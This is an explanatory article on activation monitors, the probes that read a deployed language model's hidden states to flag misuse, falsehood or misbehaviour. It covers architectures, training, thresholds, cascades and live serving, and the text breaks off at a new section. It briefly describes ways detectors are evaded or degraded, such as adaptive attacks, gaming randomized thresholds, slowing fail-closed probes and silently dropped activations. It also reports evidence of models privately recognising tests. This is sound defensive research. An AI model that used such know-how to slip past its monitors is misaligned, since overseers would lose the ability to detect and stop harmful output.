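# Monitoring a deployed AI model's internal activations with separate detectors

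## What an activation monitor is

An activation monitor is a detector that runs beside a neural network, reads the numbers the network computes on the way to its output, and turns them into a score. The detector does not change the network's computation. When the score is high enough, the surrounding system logs the case, passes it to a person or a check that uses more compute, or blocks the answer. Most current work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. The detectors look for things like requests for help with a cyberattack, false statements, or a model cheating on its task.

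The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) divides the oversight of advanced AI systems into auditing before deployment, monitoring during use and investigating incidents afterwards. Activation monitors are tools for monitoring during use, although developers also use closely related tools in audits.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model works on tokens: words or pieces of words. It first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a layer does not discard the old vector. It adds to it, twice. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the full equations; leaving aside some rescaling, they come down to this:

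x(l) = x(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

Here x(l) is the vector at one position in the text after layer l. The term a(l) comes from the layer's attention heads, which collect information from the vectors at this position and all earlier ones. The term f(l) comes from a feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix to get one number for every token in the vocabulary. It converts these numbers into probabilities, draws the next token from them, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

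The vectors in between are the hidden states, or activations. ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, a mid-sized open model from Baidu, has 28 layers and 2,560 numbers per vector, according to *SLEM* (2026), a paper on merging parts of such models. Counting one vector per token per layer, a 1,000-token prompt produces about 72 million numbers.

A detector could read any of these, the output of a single attention head, or the neurons inside a feed-forward network. Detectors usually read the running sum x(l), which researchers call the residual stream. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) gives the reason as a formal proposition: in a standard transformer, the residual stream is the only channel through which the parts of the network communicate across layers and positions. The upper half of the model can therefore get information about a prompt only from the residual stream vectors that the lower half produces.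 A detector halfway up that reads these vectors at every position has access to all of that information. A detector that reads only the last token has access to less, and neither has access to what the later layers compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting misuse, uses activations from a layer in the middle of the model.

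### The definition and its borders

An activation monitor is a detector with three properties. It is separate from the model and has its own parameters, so an engineer could delete it without changing the model. It reads the model's activations but does not modify them. Its result is used to log, escalate or block the model's output, never to change the computation that produces that output. The most common kind is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations with labels such as "harmful" and "harmless".

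An activation monitor differs from the more familiar text monitor only in what it reads. Both are separate from the model they watch, and the verdict of each acts on that model's output. A text monitor is a second language model that judges the written input, output or reasoning of the first. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) describes AI companies, outside organisations and governments as already using AI models this way. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* lists an agent's actions, outputs, neural activations and chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) as things a monitor could be given. A detector is an activation monitor only if it reads the activations of the model being watched. A text monitor has activations too, but they come from a second model processing the first one's words.

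Steering fails the read-only condition because it adds a vector to the model's hidden states while the model is running, which changes the output. Steering and monitoring are easy to confuse because both can use the same direction in activation space. A monitor can use a probe to measure activations along the direction that separates positive from negative sentences. Ferrando and colleagues explain that subtracting a multiple of that direction from the residual stream is enough to steer a model into writing text of the opposite sentiment.

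*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that can be used both to read a model's activations and to steer the model. It uses two modified copies of the language model. One translates an activation into a passage of text, and the other turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards descriptions from which the second copy can rebuild the original activation. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the description already mentioned a rabbit, and the model went on to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers then edited the description, replacing the rabbit with a mouse and the carrots with cheese. They converted both versions back into activations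 and added the difference to the model's own activation at the line break. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the intervention worked only about half the time. Changing the activation in this way is steering, so a system that did it would no longer count as a monitor.

Safety training also falls outside the definition, because it changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the network computes, and doesn't produce a separate detector. Kramár and colleagues turn to monitoring because training a model to refuse harmful requests is not yet robust enough. A 2024 workshop abstract, *Activation Monitoring*, likewise presents monitors as a second layer of defence after safety training.

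A gate that stops the model in mid-answer is still an activation monitor. It interrupts the user's answer, but it controls only whether more tokens follow. The network computes every token it does produce exactly as it would with no gate attached. Kramár and colleagues describe a gate of this kind, in which the system can start a countermeasure instead of generating more tokens if the probe's score is above the threshold. If the system instead responded to the alarm by pushing the hidden states towards a refusal, it would be steering the model.

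### Why read activations when the text is there

The main hope is that a model may represent something internally that it does not write down. The rabbit is a harmless example, since the hidden state contained the rhyme before the model had written any of the line. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's own summary of the same research, gives a more serious one. A model that recognises that Anthropic is testing it for misbehaviour may behave well for that reason alone. In a test of destructive actions during coding, the descriptions of Claude's activations showed signs of such recognition 16% of the time, although Claude never wrote that it was being tested. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of coding problems, and under 1% on real conversations from users who had agreed to share them.

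The descriptions sometimes include invented details, and nobody can verify a claim about a belief the model hasn't written down, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. But the figure is, as expected, higher on tests than in real use, and it falls when they rewrite the test to be more realistic. This is decent evidence that the activations carry some information about being tested, but much weaker evidence that the true share on SWE-bench Verified is 26%.

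The obvious alternative is to read a model's written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint statement in favour of that method, concedes that it misses some misbehaviour and that the ability to use it may be easily lost.

A second hope is that monitoring activations will save money. Kramár and colleagues point out that checking every interaction with a comparably capable language model could double the cost of running the service. The model already computes its activations in order to answer, so the only extra expense is the probe, which is cheap partly because it answers one question, fixed in advance. This argument holds for small classifiers but not for every tool that reads activations. Anthropic's tool for describing activations in text generates hundreds of tokens per activation, and Anthropic considers it impractical to run on every token of a long transcript.

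Activation monitors can also be useful even if they are no better than text monitors. *Activation Monitoring* reports that probes' errors were uncorrelated with those of text classifiers. Where that holds, a system with both can catch cases that either one alone would miss.

### Four measures on ten cases

A small invented example is enough to define the few measures used to judge how well a monitor works. Suppose a monitor gives ten requests scores between 0 and 1. The four harmful requests score 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, and the six harmless ones score 0.70, 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05.

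The *threshold* is the score above which the monitor raises an alarm. The *detection rate*, also called recall, is the share of harmful cases that raise one. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that do. Moving the threshold trades the two rates against each other:

| Threshold | Harmful cases flagged | Detection rate | Harmless cases flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
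| 0.75 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 0 of 6 | 0% |
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 1 of 6 | 17% |
| 0.20 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 3 of 6 | 50% |

The fourth measure, *AUROC*, doesn't use a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. (AUROC is short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", which plots detection rate against false positive rate.) The four harmful and six harmless cases here form 24 pairs. The harmful cases at 0.95 and 0.80 each score above all six harmless ones, the case at 0.60 scores above five, and the case at 0.30 scores above four. The harmful case therefore scores higher in 21 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.875.

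AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors, but detectors with the same AUROC can perform differently at the threshold used in practice. If the four harmful scores were instead 0.95, 0.65, 0.60 and 0.45, the harmful cases would still score higher in 21 of the 24 pairs, so the AUROC would still be 0.875. But at the threshold of 0.75, where there are no false alarms, the monitor would catch one harmful case instead of two. Anyone who can tolerate very few false alarms needs to know the detection rate at a threshold that keeps them rare.

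### From image classifiers to language models

Probes began as a research tool. According to Ferrando and colleagues, language-processing researchers introduced them in 2015. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced them to image recognition. At each layer of a network, they trained a simple linear classifier to name the object in the picture using only that layer's activations. They compared the probes to thermometers because probes take readings at many points in a network without affecting it. In ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, the probe's error rate fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last.

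A layer cannot add information about the picture that was not in its input, but according to Alain and Bengio, the later layers put the information into a form that a simple classifier can use. The same applies to every monitor in use today, so a probe can fail at one layer and succeed at a later one even though both layers contain the information. An accurate probe shows that the activations correlate with the label, but Ferrando and colleagues stress that this is no evidence that the model uses the information.

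Meanwhile, other researchers were attaching detectors to image classifiers for safety. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) studied images that an attacker has altered slightly, often invisibly to a person, to make a classifier get them wrong. They trained a classifier, froze its weights, and attached a small detector network to one of its hidden layers to tell altered images from genuine ones. If the detector flagged an image, a human could then make the decision. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, the detector was right more than 80% of the time against every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%.

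Those attackers had no access to the detector. When Metzen and colleagues let the attack take the detector into account, detection dropped close to chance at some settings, while the classifier still failed on most images. Training the detector against such attacks brought detection back above 70%. As future work, they suggested using the detector's signal to train the classifier itself, which would have made the method a form of safety training. *Non-Intrusive Detection of Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks via Observer Networks* (2020) put a detector on every intermediate layer and combined their votes, reaching an average accuracy of 92.74% on one dataset and 90.53% on another.

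All these detectors learn from examples of what they are meant to catch. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes a monitor, designed with self-driving cars in mind, that records normal activations instead. For each class of image, it stores which neurons near the output were on or off each time the network classified a training image correctly. In operation, it warns if the current pattern differs from every stored pattern by more than a set number of neurons.

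Their results on handwritten digits show the usual trade-off between false alarms and missed errors. The network misread 1.19% of the images, or 119 in 10,000. With no deviation allowed, the reported percentages work out to 766 warnings per 10,000 images, 82 of them for real errors, which gives a detection rate of 69% and a false positive rate of 7%. With two neurons allowed to differ, only 60 warnings remain, 19 of them for real errors. Cheng and colleagues emphasise that nearly a third of these warnings are correct, but the monitor now misses 100 of the 119 errors. They also claim a guarantee that a trained detector cannot give, which is that a warning always means an unseen pattern. This guarantee covers only novelty, and a network can be wrong on a familiar pattern or right on a new one.

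*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) describes later monitors that refine the stored record by keeping the lowest and highest value of each neuron across the training data. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), an overview of the field, notes that most of the methods it presents leave open the basic design question of which layer to monitor.

Researchers turned to language models at about that time. Most earlier probing of language networks had used BERT, a model for analysing text, and had looked for grammatical information such as parts of speech or sentence structure. Ferrando and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and early 2024 that trained probes on models that generate text. Researchers working on these models took up questions closer to safety, such as whether a statement is true or whether a model is about to act on a hidden trigger.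 By the end of 2024, *Activation Monitoring* was calling probes that oversee a deployed language model "activation monitors" and comparing them directly with text classifiers on accuracy, false positives and resistance to attack.

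## How the detector is built and attached to the model

To build a probe, a developer collects labelled text, runs the model over it and records the activations. The developer then chooses which layers to read, trains a classifier, decides how to combine many token scores into one, and sets a threshold. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026), which presents open-source software for running probes on live traffic, gives an example using GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Khatri ran GPT-2 over 2,000 online comments, half of which human raters had marked as toxic, saved one vector from the last token of each, and trained a logistic regression on these vectors. A run took about four minutes on a laptop, nearly all of it spent recording activations. Khatri then attached the probe at layer 6 with a threshold of 0.5. A friendly remark about a recipe scored 0.025 and GPT-2 went on writing, while an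 insult scored 0.991 and the software stopped GPT-2 after one token.

A large service follows the same steps, but its conversations can run to a million tokens, many of its harmless requests look like harmful ones, and its users are waiting for an answer. Most of the more elaborate designs are meant to address one of these problems.

### Collecting text and recording activations

If every training text about computer security were an attack, a probe could do well in training just by detecting the topic. Kramár and colleagues therefore include harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. Their training set has only 3,175 prompts. For *Telling FIBS* (2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues collected 163,016 transcripts and used up to 152,980 of them to train probes that detect false statements, mostly ones that contradict something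 earlier in the text. Exactly half of the collected transcripts contain a falsehood. The researchers controlled for length and number of messages so that the probes could not use these as shortcuts.

Alfano, Stein and colleagues built the Iris Cyber Probe to detect attempts to use Beam, a language model from the company Reflection AI, for cyberattacks (*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, 2026). They trained it on 52,387 conversations totaling 2.1 billion tokens. Some came from real use and some from outside vendors. The rest came from an automated attacker, a language model that tries to talk another model into a harmful task and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else.

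Nobody can label that much text by hand, so a language model does it. The probe learns that model's mistakes along with its correct labels. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's defences against requests for help with weapons. The researchers trained a probe to reproduce the probabilities assigned by a much larger classifier, but plain yes-or-no labels worked about as well.

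Next, the developer runs the texts through the model, with its weights frozen, and records the activations. Another model may have written these texts. Alfano and colleagues fed conversations from other models through Beam, because a probe for Beam has to be trained on Beam's activations. A probe therefore fits only one model, so a developer who replaces the model has to train a new probe.

Beam's activation vectors have 5,120 numbers each. At two bytes per number, one layer's activations for 2.1 billion tokens take up about 22 terabytes. Kramár and colleagues, whose probes read one layer, still recommend saving activations to disk because it makes trying new probe designs much quicker. For a probe that reads every layer, like Cunningham and colleagues', recomputing the activations during training can make more sense. The interpretability company Goodfire modified an inference server so it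 could record activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, in a single overnight run.

Recording software can easily capture the wrong tensor. vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, saves time in some models by postponing the addition that completes the residual stream. In those models, the first tensor a layer returns is only the feed-forward output f(l) rather than the running sum x(l). A probe trained on x(l) would still produce scores from f(l), but they would be meaningless, and no error message would appear. Khatri's software does the missing addition. Before each release, a test compares its recordings with those from a second serving program and fails if they differ by more than 0.1%.

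### Choosing layers and training the classifier

Kramár and colleagues read the layer halfway through the model. Alfano and colleagues tried three layers and kept the one that did best on validation data, labelled text set aside for such choices. The exact layer may not matter much. In Khatri's experiment, the probes at layers 3, 6, 9 and 11 of GPT-2 differed by no more than the sampling error of the test.

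The simplest classifier is the linear probe. It multiplies each number in the vector x by a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant:

z = w·x + b

The result z is called a logit. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns it into a probability, so a logit of 0 becomes 50%, +4 becomes 98% and −1 becomes 27%. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the binary cross-entropy, a penalty of −log σ(z) for each harmful example and −log(1 − σ(z)) for each harmless one. The penalty is much larger for a wrong prediction made with high confidence than for one made with low confidence.

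A linear probe can only measure how far an activation x lies along one direction. Many designs therefore first pass x through a small neural network, y = MLP(x), which can respond to combinations of features. In Kramár and colleagues' probes, this network has two layers of width 100.

Such a network starts from random weights, which affect the result. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 starting points and kept the trained network with the lowest validation error. This lowered their weighted test error by 0.008 on average compared with a typical starting point. Switching from the linear probe to the best design lowered it more, from 0.064 to 0.025. The designs differ mainly in how they combine the scores of different tokens.

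### Combining the token scores

A text with n tokens gives n vectors, but the system has to make one decision. *Mean pooling* averages the scores:

f = (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ

Averaging the token scores works if most of a harmful text is harmful. Suppose a 10,000-token text contains 50 harmful tokens, each with a score of +4, and 9,950 harmless ones, each with a score of −1. The scores add up to 200 − 9,950 = −9,750, so the mean is −0.975. An entirely harmless text would have a mean of −1, so the threshold would have to fall within a gap of 0.025 to separate the two texts. In a 100-token text, the same 50 harmful tokens would give a mean of +1.5.

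The maximum score is +4 in both texts, however long they are. But using the maximum also makes false alarms more likely in longer texts, because they have more tokens that might get a high score by accident. If each harmless token had a 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, then 1% of 1,000-token texts, 63% of 100,000-token texts and nearly all million-token texts would raise a false alarm. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the true increase is probably slower.

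On inputs of several hundred thousand tokens, Kramár and colleagues' mean-pooled probe missed 99% of attacks, and two of their maximum-based probes flagged 44% and 82% of harmless inputs.

Two designs lie between the mean and the maximum. An *exponential moving average* updates a running score at every token and then takes the highest value it reached:

EMAⱼ = α(w·xⱼ) + (1 − α)EMAⱼ₋₁

With α = 0.5, the setting Kramár and colleagues used, each new token counts for half of the running score. A *rolling window* averages the scores in every run of, say, ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest average. The table compares the designs on two texts of 10,000 tokens. In both texts, the harmful tokens are consecutive and all other tokens score −1.

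| Design | Harmless text with one stray +4 | Harmful text with fifty +4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.00 | −0.975 |
| Highest moving average | +1.5 | +4 |
| Highest ten-token mean | −0.5 | +4 |
| Maximum | +4 | +4 |

With a threshold of +2, only the moving average and the rolling window classify both texts correctly. The window is less prone to false alarms, since two stray tokens in a row would raise the moving average to +2.75 but the window only to 0. However, it can miss a harmful passage that is much shorter than the window.

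### Attention probes and MultiMax

All of these designs give tokens fixed weights, or pick a token only by its score. An *attention probe* computes the weights from the activations:

f = Σⱼ aⱼ(v·yⱼ), where aⱼ = exp(q·yⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(q·yᵢ)

Training sets a vector q, which determines how much each token counts, and a vector v, which determines what the token contributes to the score. A probe usually has several such pairs, called heads, and adds up their results.

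This reduces dilution without removing it, because the weights have to add up to 1. For the 50 harmful tokens in the 10,000-token text to get half of the total weight, each needs 199 times the weight of a harmless token, so its q·y has to be higher by log 199, or about 5.3. For the same 50 tokens in a million-token text, the gap has to be 9.9. Training only on short texts doesn't require a probe to produce such a gap. In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe trained on short texts flagged none of the long harmless inputs and missed 88% of the long attacks, even though they write that attention probes raise too many alarms on long inputs.

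They replaced the weighted average with a maximum and called the result *MultiMax*:

f = Σₕ maxⱼ(vₕ·yⱼ)

Each head h picks the token with its own highest score, so extra harmless text cannot dilute the result. It can still add false alarms, as with any maximum. The design they chose for further experiments, the *Max of Rolling Means Attention Probe*, therefore computes the attention-weighted average inside each window of ten tokens and takes the highest:

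f = maxₜ [Σⱼ aⱼ(v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ aⱼ], with both sums over the ten tokens ending at t

Harmless text outside the window no longer affects the score, and the other nine tokens in the window usually dilute the effect of a single odd one. That token can still determine the score if q gives it nearly all the weight.

Kramár and colleagues also searched for designs with AlphaEvolve, a program that uses a language model to rewrite code repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. Starting from an attention probe, it tried about 2,500 designs. The researchers examined two of them. Both took a maximum over tokens, much like MultiMax, and one also used the minimum.

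An attention probe needs to keep only two numbers per head while a model is writing, the current average A and the sum of exponentials Z, even though each new token changes all the weights. For a new token with s = q·y, the probe adds exp(s) to Z, then moves A a fraction exp(s)/Z of the way towards v·y, after which it can discard the activation.

### Recurrent probes

The Iris probe keeps a longer memory. It compresses each 5,120-number activation to a vector y of 64 numbers and uses that to update a state h of 128 numbers. The update rule, from a type of network called a minGRU, is a moving average with adjustable weights:

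hₜ = (1 − gₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + gₜ ⊙ cₜ

Here ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The probe computes both the new content cₜ and the gate gₜ from yₜ, and every gate value lies between 0 and 1. A gate value near 0 leaves the corresponding number in the state almost unchanged, and a value near 1 mostly replaces it with new content. Each of the 128 numbers has its own update rate, which depends on the token, whereas the ordinary moving average uses the same α for every token. A final linear layer turns the state into a score.

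A recurrent probe has the advantage that earlier messages can affect how it scores later ones. A command that wipes a disk may be routine maintenance or sabotage, depending on what the user said several messages before. Alfano and colleagues' comparison suggests that giving the probe its own memory helps when there is enough data, even though the language model's activations already carry some of this context through attention to earlier tokens. With 10,000 labelled chunks of text, the recurrent probe located harm about as well as a probe with no memory, and it outperformed that probe as they added data.

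### Reading many layers at once

Different layers may represent different things, so several designs read more than one. In the simplest design, Cunningham and colleagues join the vectors from all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4 into one long vector and train a linear probe on it. This probe missed fewer recorded attempts to extract weapons information than versions that read fewer layers.

Hollinsworth and colleagues read six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth, and compared three ways of combining them. The first is to train a separate probe for each layer and average the probes' probabilities. This requires few parameters, but it cannot detect a pattern that combines one feature in an early layer with another in a late one.

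The second, the *early-fusion covariance* probe, joins the six vectors at each token and compresses them to 64 numbers. It then computes the average over tokens, μ, and the covariance matrix, C, which records which of the 64 numbers tend to rise and fall together from token to token. After smoothing C and taking its matrix square root S, the probe computes

f = w·[z, μ] + c, where zₖ = aₖ·S bₖ for k = 1 to 256

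The covariance keeps information that an average discards. If two features are each present in half of the tokens, their averages are the same whether they appear in the same tokens or in different ones, but their covariance differs. The order of the tokens does not affect this probe's output.

The third is the *axial* probe, a small transformer. Its attention heads combine information first across tokens, using only the current and earlier positions, and then across the six layers. Alternating between the two takes much less compute than letting every combination of token and layer attend to every other. For Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model, the six linear probes have about 25,000 parameters in total, the covariance probe has 3.2 million and the axial probe 7.3 million.

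### Losses and labels for scoring every token

A monitor that runs while the model writes needs a sensible score at every token, but the training label often applies to the whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one later becomes harmful. Ordinary training pushes the paragraph's score up in one exchange and down in the other, so the probe learns to score it at 50%, even though the paragraph is harmless in both.

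Cunningham and colleagues solve this with a *softmax-weighted loss*. They average the logits over a sliding window of 16 tokens to get z̄ₜ, compute the usual cross-entropy at each position, and weight it by how high the probe scores that position:

L = Σₜ uₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), where uₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

BCE is the binary cross-entropy, y is the label and τ is a temperature. A low temperature puts nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring position, and a high one spreads it evenly.

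For example, if a harmful exchange has three positions with logits −4, −4 and +2, an ordinary average gives a loss of 2.72, mostly because the probe gave the two harmless positions low scores. With τ = 1, the third position gets 99.5% of the weight and the loss falls to 0.15. The probe can therefore keep scoring the harmless opening as harmless. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalizes even a single high score, because that score gets most of the weight. This matches deployment, where one alarm is enough to stop the answer.

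After training the probe, Cunningham and colleagues replace the 16-token window with an exponential moving average to save memory when the probe runs. The average requires storing only one number between tokens instead of 16.

Alfano and colleagues also change the labels. They divide each conversation into chunks, such as a single request, action or explanation, and label each chunk separately. A language model picks the boundaries, and a language-model judge then works through a fixed graph of questions about the cyber policy. When an answer is uncertain, the judge explores both branches, and it labels a chunk only if every branch leads to the same verdict. Unlabelled chunks remain in the conversation as context but add nothing to the loss. The researchers apply the softmax weighting within each labelled chunk.

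This matters most when a model refuses. If a user asks for malware and the model refuses, a label for the whole conversation marks it as harmful without showing which part was. Chunk labels mark the request as harmful and the refusal as harmless, so the alarm can stop once the refusal begins. The researchers trained otherwise identical probes on both kinds of label and measured AUROC over false positive rates up to 10%, rescaled so that random guessing still scores 0.5. In one of three comparisons, chunk labels gave 0.90 for finding harmful requests, against 0.64 for whole-conversation labels. For deciding whether a conversation contained harm anywhere, whole-conversation labels were slightly better, at 0.96 against 0.95. Chunk labels are worth the extra labeling work if the system has to act at the right moment, but much less so if it only has to pick out conversations for later review.

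### Cost per token, thresholds and cascades

A dot product with a vector of d numbers takes about 2d arithmetic operations. Cunningham and colleagues use the rule of thumb that a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token, leaving out a part that depends on the length of the text. For a 70-billion-parameter model whose vectors have 8,192 numbers, a linear probe on one layer takes about 16,000 operations per token and a full pass of the model takes 140 billion, about 8.5 million times as many. A linear probe that reads all 80 layers needs 1.3 million operations, still about 100,000 times fewer than the full pass. The Iris probe needs about 690,000, and 95% of these go into compressing the activation from 5,120 numbers to 64.

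The last step in building the probe is to set the threshold. Kramár and colleagues choose the one with the lowest weighted error on validation data, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack.

A system can also use two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, and send the cases in between to a text monitor. This is a *cascade*:

- If the probe's score is τ₁ or lower, the system treats the case as harmless.
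- If the score is between τ₁ and τ₂, the text monitor decides.
- If the score is τ₂ or higher, the system treats the case as harmful.

With τ₁ = 0.20 and τ₂ = 0.75, the probe clears the three lowest-scoring of the ten requests from the previous section, all harmless, and flags the two highest-scoring, both harmful. The other five go to the text monitor. If it classifies all five correctly, the cascade makes no mistakes, even though the text monitor processes only half of the requests. No single threshold on the probe's score could separate the harmless requests from the harmful ones, because one harmless request scored 0.70 and one harmful request scored only 0.30.

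To choose the two thresholds, Kramár and colleagues first send every validation case to the text monitor. Then, working inward from both ends of the score range, they let the probe decide more of the cases, always choosing those that add the least error per call saved. Error can fall as they do this, since the probe is sometimes right where the text monitor is wrong. The lowest-error setting needs no randomness. A system could meet an exact budget by choosing at random between two pairs of thresholds, but an attacker could then resend the same request until the system chose the pair that let it through.

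Cunningham and colleagues use a variant in which the probe never blocks anything on its own. A score above one threshold sends the exchange to a fine-tuned text classifier, and the final score combines both logits:

z = 0.55 z(probe) + 0.45 z(classifier)

The probe's threshold can be low because an alarm leads only to a second check. Keeping the probe's logit in the final score helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. A cascade misses any harmful case that scores below the lower threshold, because the text monitor never receives it.

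### Features, novelty and rules

Some probes take features from a *sparse autoencoder* as input instead of raw activations. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a long list of features, nearly all of which are zero for any given token. Tillman and Mossing (2025) report in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* that this works better than using raw activations when computing power is limited. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes using such probes to find personal data in the traffic of Rakuten's AI agents. The probes were trained on synthetic data and generalized to real data much better than other probes did.

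All of these methods need labelled examples. *Novelty detectors* need only ordinary traffic, like the image monitor that stores which neurons are normally on or off. For hidden states, a standard method is to compute the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the activations on ordinary traffic and to score each new activation by its squared Mahalanobis distance:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

This method counts a deviation more heavily in directions where ordinary activations vary little. In principle, it can catch a kind of attack nobody has thought of. But it has the same weakness as the image monitor. It may flag a harmless question because it is in a rare language, and miss an attack worded like everyday programming.

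Another way to build a detector without examples of harm is to use a question. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic recorded a model's activations when the answer to "Are you doing something dangerous?" was "yes" and when it was "no", then subtracted one from the other. The difference is a direction, and the detector scores a new activation by how far it lies along that direction. The method assumes that this direction also separates dangerous from safe behaviour, which only tests can establish.

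A normal probe detects a single broad category, such as cybercrime, and doesn't show why it raised an alarm. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) reports on GAVEL, a research project that detects many small concepts and combines them with logical rules. A rule for phishing, for example, might require "create content", "personal information" and other concepts. People could read, share and change the rules without retraining anything, much as security teams already share rules for recognising malware. But each concept still needs its own detector, and the detectors' errors compound. If a rule requires three concepts and each detector finds its concept 90% of the time, independently of the others, the rule catches only 73% of cases.

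*Decoders* put activations into words. Anthropic's tool from the previous section describes an activation without the operator specifying what to look for. Activation Oracles, which Chua presents in a post on the forum LessWrong, are language models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. An operator can ask a new question without training a new probe. But both methods require running a language model for each output, and the output may be wrong.

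### Asking a question after the exchange

The probes described so far read only activations that the model computes anyway. Other methods run the model a little longer to produce activations that are easier to read. To monitor an agent, Hollinsworth and colleagues add a question after each of its actions, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They fill in the answer themselves, once as "Yes." and once as "No.", and record the probe's score for each. The final score is the difference between the two, which cancels out anything about the conversation that raises both equally, such as an alarming topic.

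The question has to go into a separate copy of the conversation, or it would affect what the agent does next. The copy can reuse the model's stored computations for the earlier text, so the model only has to process the new tokens. For a 70-billion-parameter model, a 20-token question takes about 2.8 trillion operations. That is 4% of the operations the model needs to write a 500-token step, but well over a hundred million times as many as one dot product takes. Tillman and Mossing call the general approach *prompted probing* and recommend it where the extra computing power is available, because it needs fewer training examples and generalises well.

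A related approach uses an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how the model behaves. A developer trains the adapter to make the model report on what it has just done. The adapter is switched on after the exchange, so it doesn't affect the original answer.

In both cases the detector reads activations from the model processing a question about the exchange, or from a modified model doing so, whereas a pure probe reads the computation that produced the answer. The extra step may bring out information that was hard to read before, but it can also lose or distort information. If the adapter's report is written text, the method is closer to a text monitor with access to the first model's stored computations.

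### Running the detector on live traffic

A serving program processes many users' requests together. At each step, their activations are in one large table, whose rows change as requests start and finish. The detector must therefore match each row to its request and token at every step. A mistake could stop one user's answer because of what another user wrote. Khatri's software recomputes the assignment at every step and raises an error if it finds an unrecognised request.

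The operator can then run the probe *inline* or *asynchronously*. With inline reading, the model waits for the probe's result, so the probe can stop the answer. With asynchronous reading, the probe processes activations from a queue without delaying the model. The alarm may come after the user has read the text, so this method suits logging and later review better than blocking.

Inline reading needs a rule for when the probe is too slow or crashes. The operator can set a time limit, for example 250 milliseconds, and choose what happens when it runs out. A system that *fails open* lets the output through unchecked, while one that *fails closed* stops it. Khatri recommends failing open for quality monitors and failing closed for safety monitors, where unchecked output is worse than an answer that breaks off. But if a system fails closed, a fault in the probe can shut down the whole service,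 and anyone who finds a way to slow the probe down can cause a shutdown on purpose.

Undercurrent also has a circuit breaker. After five failures in a row, it stops applying the time limit, logs a warning and raises a flag. According to Khatri, the model then waits for as long as the probe takes. This avoids a long series of automatic decisions, but the delay has no limit.

Asynchronous reading requires a similar choice when the queue is full. The software can drop the oldest entries, drop the newest, or make the model wait. Khatri tested these options with a deliberately slow probe that took about twice as long per token as the model. Whether the software dropped the oldest or the newest entries, the model ran at nearly its normal speed, but the probe processed only about half of the 1,008 activations. When the model had to wait, the probe processed all of them, but the model's speed fell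 by 53%. The probe never checks dropped activations, and someone looking only at the alarms would not notice that they were missed.

Even when an inline probe raises an alarm immediately, the model usually produces at least one more token, because vLLM schedules a whole step before it checks for cancelled requests. Waiting for a slow probe also delays every other request in the same batch. Alfano and colleagues get around the late stop by holding back each token until its score arrives, so the user receives nothing that the probe hasn't checked.

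They measured how much the probe slowed Beam with 64 simultaneous users and Beam running on four graphics processors. When the probe shared one of the four, output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. When the probe had a fifth processor to itself, output fell by only 0.6%, the figure given in the paper's abstract. That figure doesn't account for the extra processor. Output per processor fell by about 20%, so sharing was cheaper for an operator who pays by the processor.

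## Theory: what hidden states can and cannot reveal

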